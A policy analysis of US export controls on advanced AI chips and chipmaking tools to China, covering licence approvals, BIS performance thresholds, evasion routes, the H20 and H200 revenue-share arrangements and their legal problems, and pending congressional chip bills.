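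Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, together received approval for 272,000 chips, about 31% of the total. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. His percentage is right, but it describes approvals, and the entries in the records read "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A Commerce official had testified in July that "very few" chips had shipped, and Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping that model to China.

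McGuire's broader question of whether Commerce seriously reviewed these buyers is still fair. Timing may be part of the answer, because the Pentagon added some of them to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon's list isn't one of the two that Public Law 119-34 covers. Unless BIS lists these companies too, the annual report won't include their licences, and Congress will have to keep asking about them.

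### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List covered only the companies that BIS had named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS hadn't named, or set up a new one.

BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to firms at least 50% owned by listed companies. On 10 November 2025, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. In November 2026, just before the suspension was due to expire, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 without giving a reason.

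The rule makes more work for exporters, who have to find out who owns each customer, and who owns those owners, instead of checking a name against a list. But it would cover SMIC's unnamed subsidiaries and make it pointless to set up new ones. It wouldn't have covered Honor, because Huawei had sold it, and it wouldn't cover CXMT unless listed companies owned half of it. A listed company could also avoid the rule by cutting its stake in a subsidiary to 49%.

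While the suspension lasts, selling an EAR99 item to an unnamed subsidiary generally needs no licence, so the sale won't appear in BIS's licensing data or in the annual report to Congress. To find out how much of this trade there is, committees would have to ask BIS to compare export filings with Chinese ownership records.

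## Limiting China's access to AI chips and chipmaking tools

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to sell advanced chips, or the tools used to make them, to any buyer in China. Because the requirement covers every buyer, it works even when officials don't know who owns the customer. This fits Sutter's premise that officials often can't tell China's civilian buyers from its military ones. But BIS has to define which chips are too powerful to sell, and a company can design a chip that falls just outside the definition.

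### From one company to the whole country

Huawei designed its own chips and paid TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them, so restricting American sales to Huawei didn't cut off its supply. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to close this gap. Any company that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei became subject to US controls, wherever its factory was.

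In October 2022, BIS extended its controls beyond named companies. It added certain advanced chips and chipmaking tools to the Commerce Control List, required licences for sending them to China, and limited some of the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories. In October 2023, it extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, partly to stop buyers from routing chips through them. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, such as a Tencent office in Germany.

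In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory and of tools for advanced packaging, which joins several chips to work as one. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools made abroad, but exempted countries whose policies matched US policies.

US exports of chipmaking tools to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to Sutter's 2025 Congressional Research Service report. The controls probably explain part of the fall, but these figures leave out sales through third countries. The Justice Department has been investigating whether Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, supplied SMIC through a subsidiary in South Korea. Until December 2024, BIS also kept AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker that competes with American ones, on a list of pre-approved buyers, which made it easier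 for AMEC to buy US dual-use goods.

### Nvidia's modified chips

The October 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading AI chips, because they combined high processing power with a fast link to other chips. To make the A800 and H800 for China, Nvidia kept the processing power but slowed the link, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second (GB/s) according to Sutter. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, so the slower link was a disadvantage, but BIS still judged the new chips "nearly comparable" for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

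In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using link speed as a test and adopted two measures defined in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, summed over all the chip's processing units. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres.

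The fastest version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the die area at about 800 mm², which gives a performance density of about 19.8.

The H20, which Nvidia announced for China in November 2023, uses the same kind of die but performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, and dividing that by 800 gives a density of about 3.0, close to the 2.9 in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

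| 2023 test for data-centre chips | Licence for China | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 | Full | Caught | Not caught |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Full | Caught | Not caught |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Expedited | Not caught | Not caught |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Expedited | Not caught | Not caught |

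The H20's TPP fell 32 points, or just over 1%, below the third test's threshold. Nvidia had left only 78 of the chip's 144 cores working. The rule divides TPP by the area of the whole die, so the idle cores also helped lower the chip's performance density.

Neither measure covers memory or link speed. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its link runs at 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's, and its memory is fast too. When a model answers a user, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so fast memory can make up for slower arithmetic. SemiAnalysis found that one of Nvidia's new China chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

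The thresholds suited training, which was BIS's main concern, better than running models. After BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Nvidia could still sell the H20 with that memory built in. BIS didn't require a licence for the chip until spring 2025, well over a year after Nvidia announced it. Congress could ask BIS to test chips just below the thresholds on real AI work, instead of waiting for the next revision.

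### Other ways around the controls

Companies can also buy before a rule takes effect. BIS wrote in 2023 that delaying the October 2022 controls by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. It still gave companies about a month before most of the 2023 changes took effect. Sutter writes that buyers can learn of new controls in advance because BIS makes rules slowly, and that general licences may let some sales continue after the controls take effect.

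Chinese antitrust terms may have made stockpiling easier. When China's regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. In September 2025, it announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of that approval. Beijing has imposed other terms on foreign chip companies that can conflict directly with US controls, such as a requirement to treat Chinese customers the same as others.

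Huawei got around the foreign direct product rule by using other design firms to have its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC. Contract manufacturers have trouble catching this because they can't screen designs for TPP or density and mostly rely on what customers tell them, according to a 2023 CSET analysis. BIS's 2023 rule told manufacturers to investigate designs that had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory. CSET expected this to make evasion much harder, but in November 2024 the US government reportedly ordered TSMC to stop shipping China chips for AI uses.

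The "knowledge" standard limits a company's liability for where its products end up. A company can be liable even if it knows only that a violation is likely, and the rules treat what one employee knows as known to the whole company. But it is hard to hold a seller liable when a customer has deceived it, and enforcement can be slow. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, sold to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021 and did not plead guilty until July 2025.

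BIS adds up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board, so an American exporter can't avoid the limits by splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones. But a Chinese manufacturer can make chips on older production lines and combine them in China using advanced packaging. Limits on finished chips can't prevent that, so BIS has to rely on its controls on packaging tools and memory.

Those older production lines may also help China make more advanced chips. In her August 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing, Sutter wrote that, according to several experts, up to 80% of the technology overlaps from one generation of chips to the next. A factory that learns to make 28 nm chips with American tools may gain much of what it needs for the next generation. But 80% is an upper limit and applies only to neighbouring generations. If 80% carried over at each step, about half would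 remain after three steps (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The overlap is a good reason to examine sales of older tools, but it doesn't show that every sale helps China make AI chips.

### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Supporters of selling American AI chips to China argue that sales will keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers, while a ban would push them to develop their own chips. Opponents reply that the chips fill a gap China can't yet fill itself. Sutter presents both positions in her 2025 report but observes that China's policies already promote self-reliance and restrict foreign companies as Chinese ones catch up. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, for example, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had made for China.

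This weakens the case for sales, since Beijing doesn't intend to let the dependence last. Sales could still slow Huawei by taking its customers, but only if Huawei has more trouble finding buyers than making chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the technology policy think tank IFP, argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. On that view, American chips add to China's computing power without replacing Huawei's. IFP estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Some smuggling is likely, so the real advantage would be smaller.

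If IFP is right that production is Huawei's bottleneck, controls on tools and memory matter more in the long run than controls on finished chips. Some experts consider the limits on high-bandwidth memory a key obstacle to making Huawei's Ascend chips, and China has reportedly pressed the United States to relax them.

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for the think tank CSIS, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. He recommends pairing targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. By his argument, controls can still serve a purpose, because slowing China is one of their stated aims, but Congress should ask how much time each control gains and how the United States uses that time.

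### Charging for the H20 and H200

In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25%. The H200 has more advanced memory than the H100 but, as IFP notes, the same logic die. Its total processing performance is therefore about 6.7 times the H20's. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimated that proposed changes to the controls could shrink the performance gap the controls create from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

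TSMC makes the H200 chips in Taiwan, but BIS's January 2026 rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. The importer pays a 25% tariff when the chips enter the US. President Trump's proclamation exempted chips for American data centres, research and many other domestic uses, so the tariff may apply only to chips bound for China.

Zirpoli and Elsea's Congressional Research Service analysis sets out the legal problems with the tariff. The President based it on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. But without the testing rule, these chips might never enter the United States, so critics could accuse the government of creating imports in order to tax them. Supporters can answer that the tariff might also cover some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid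 it by making chips in the United States.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) also forbids charging a fee "in connection with" a licence application. Opponents can point out that the tariff and the new licensing policy came a day apart and carried out the same deal, while supporters can reply that an import tariff is separate from the licence. The fee ban looks like a serious obstacle because Congress wrote it specifically for export licensing, though no court appears to have interpreted it.

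The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court has applied the ban even to taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exported goods. Collecting the money when the chips are imported may avoid the ban, but a court could decide that the government is taxing the chips because of where they are going. The government could more easily defend a fee that covered the cost of testing than a charge based on the chips' value.

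A court may never decide these questions. The chip companies have little reason to sue, since the government might refuse the licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders have sued the company, but only for access to its records. Congress could clarify Section 232 or the fee ban, but it can't authorise a tax that the Constitution forbids.

### Trading controls for concessions

Former officials object to making national security decisions part of trade negotiations at all. They told reporters and Congress that the US used to reject Chinese attempts to do this. In the clearest example in Sutter's report, BIS told suppliers of chip design software in May 2025 that they needed licences to sell it to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies.

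Withdrawing the software control was a reasonable trade if BIS had imposed it mainly as leverage, but if the control was necessary for security, the United States gave up protection to regain supplies that China had withheld. Either way, Beijing learned that restricting important materials could get an American control removed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026) describes a pattern in which each side delays its measures if the other does the same, which may distract from US efforts to address deeper problems. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule fits this pattern.

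Congress could ask BIS to record the security reason for each control it imposes, and to explain what has changed if it withdraws one. That would make it easier to tell whether a control is needed for security or is being used as leverage in negotiations.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way wasn't subject to its rules. CSET identified the gap in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have addressed it if the rule had remained in place.

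BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), or about 5,070 H20s.

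The rule only partly reverses BIS's old position on remote access. It also depends on the knowledge standard, and a data centre's future customers may be harder to identify than the buyer of a chip. Committees could ask BIS how it will find out who is renting the chips and how it will treat a Chinese company that splits its computing between several data centres.

### The chip bills in the defence package

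Under three proposed bills, BIS would no longer make some of these decisions. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to add the bills to the annual defence bill.

WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that the Senate version of the NDAA includes the AI OVERWATCH Act. The act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. BIS could still approve H200 sales case by case.

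The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips have been illegally diverted, such as location verification or inspections, which could give exporters and BIS better evidence about where chips end up. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" inspections, which needn't be random, so a smuggler might have time to move the chips. That version also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the first requirements.

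The United States has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking tools, but differences remain, and China can exploit them by buying from whichever country is least strict. The proposed MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on these tools.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the measures to the defence package, and that the package's text could appear within days. Congress had not yet passed the package.
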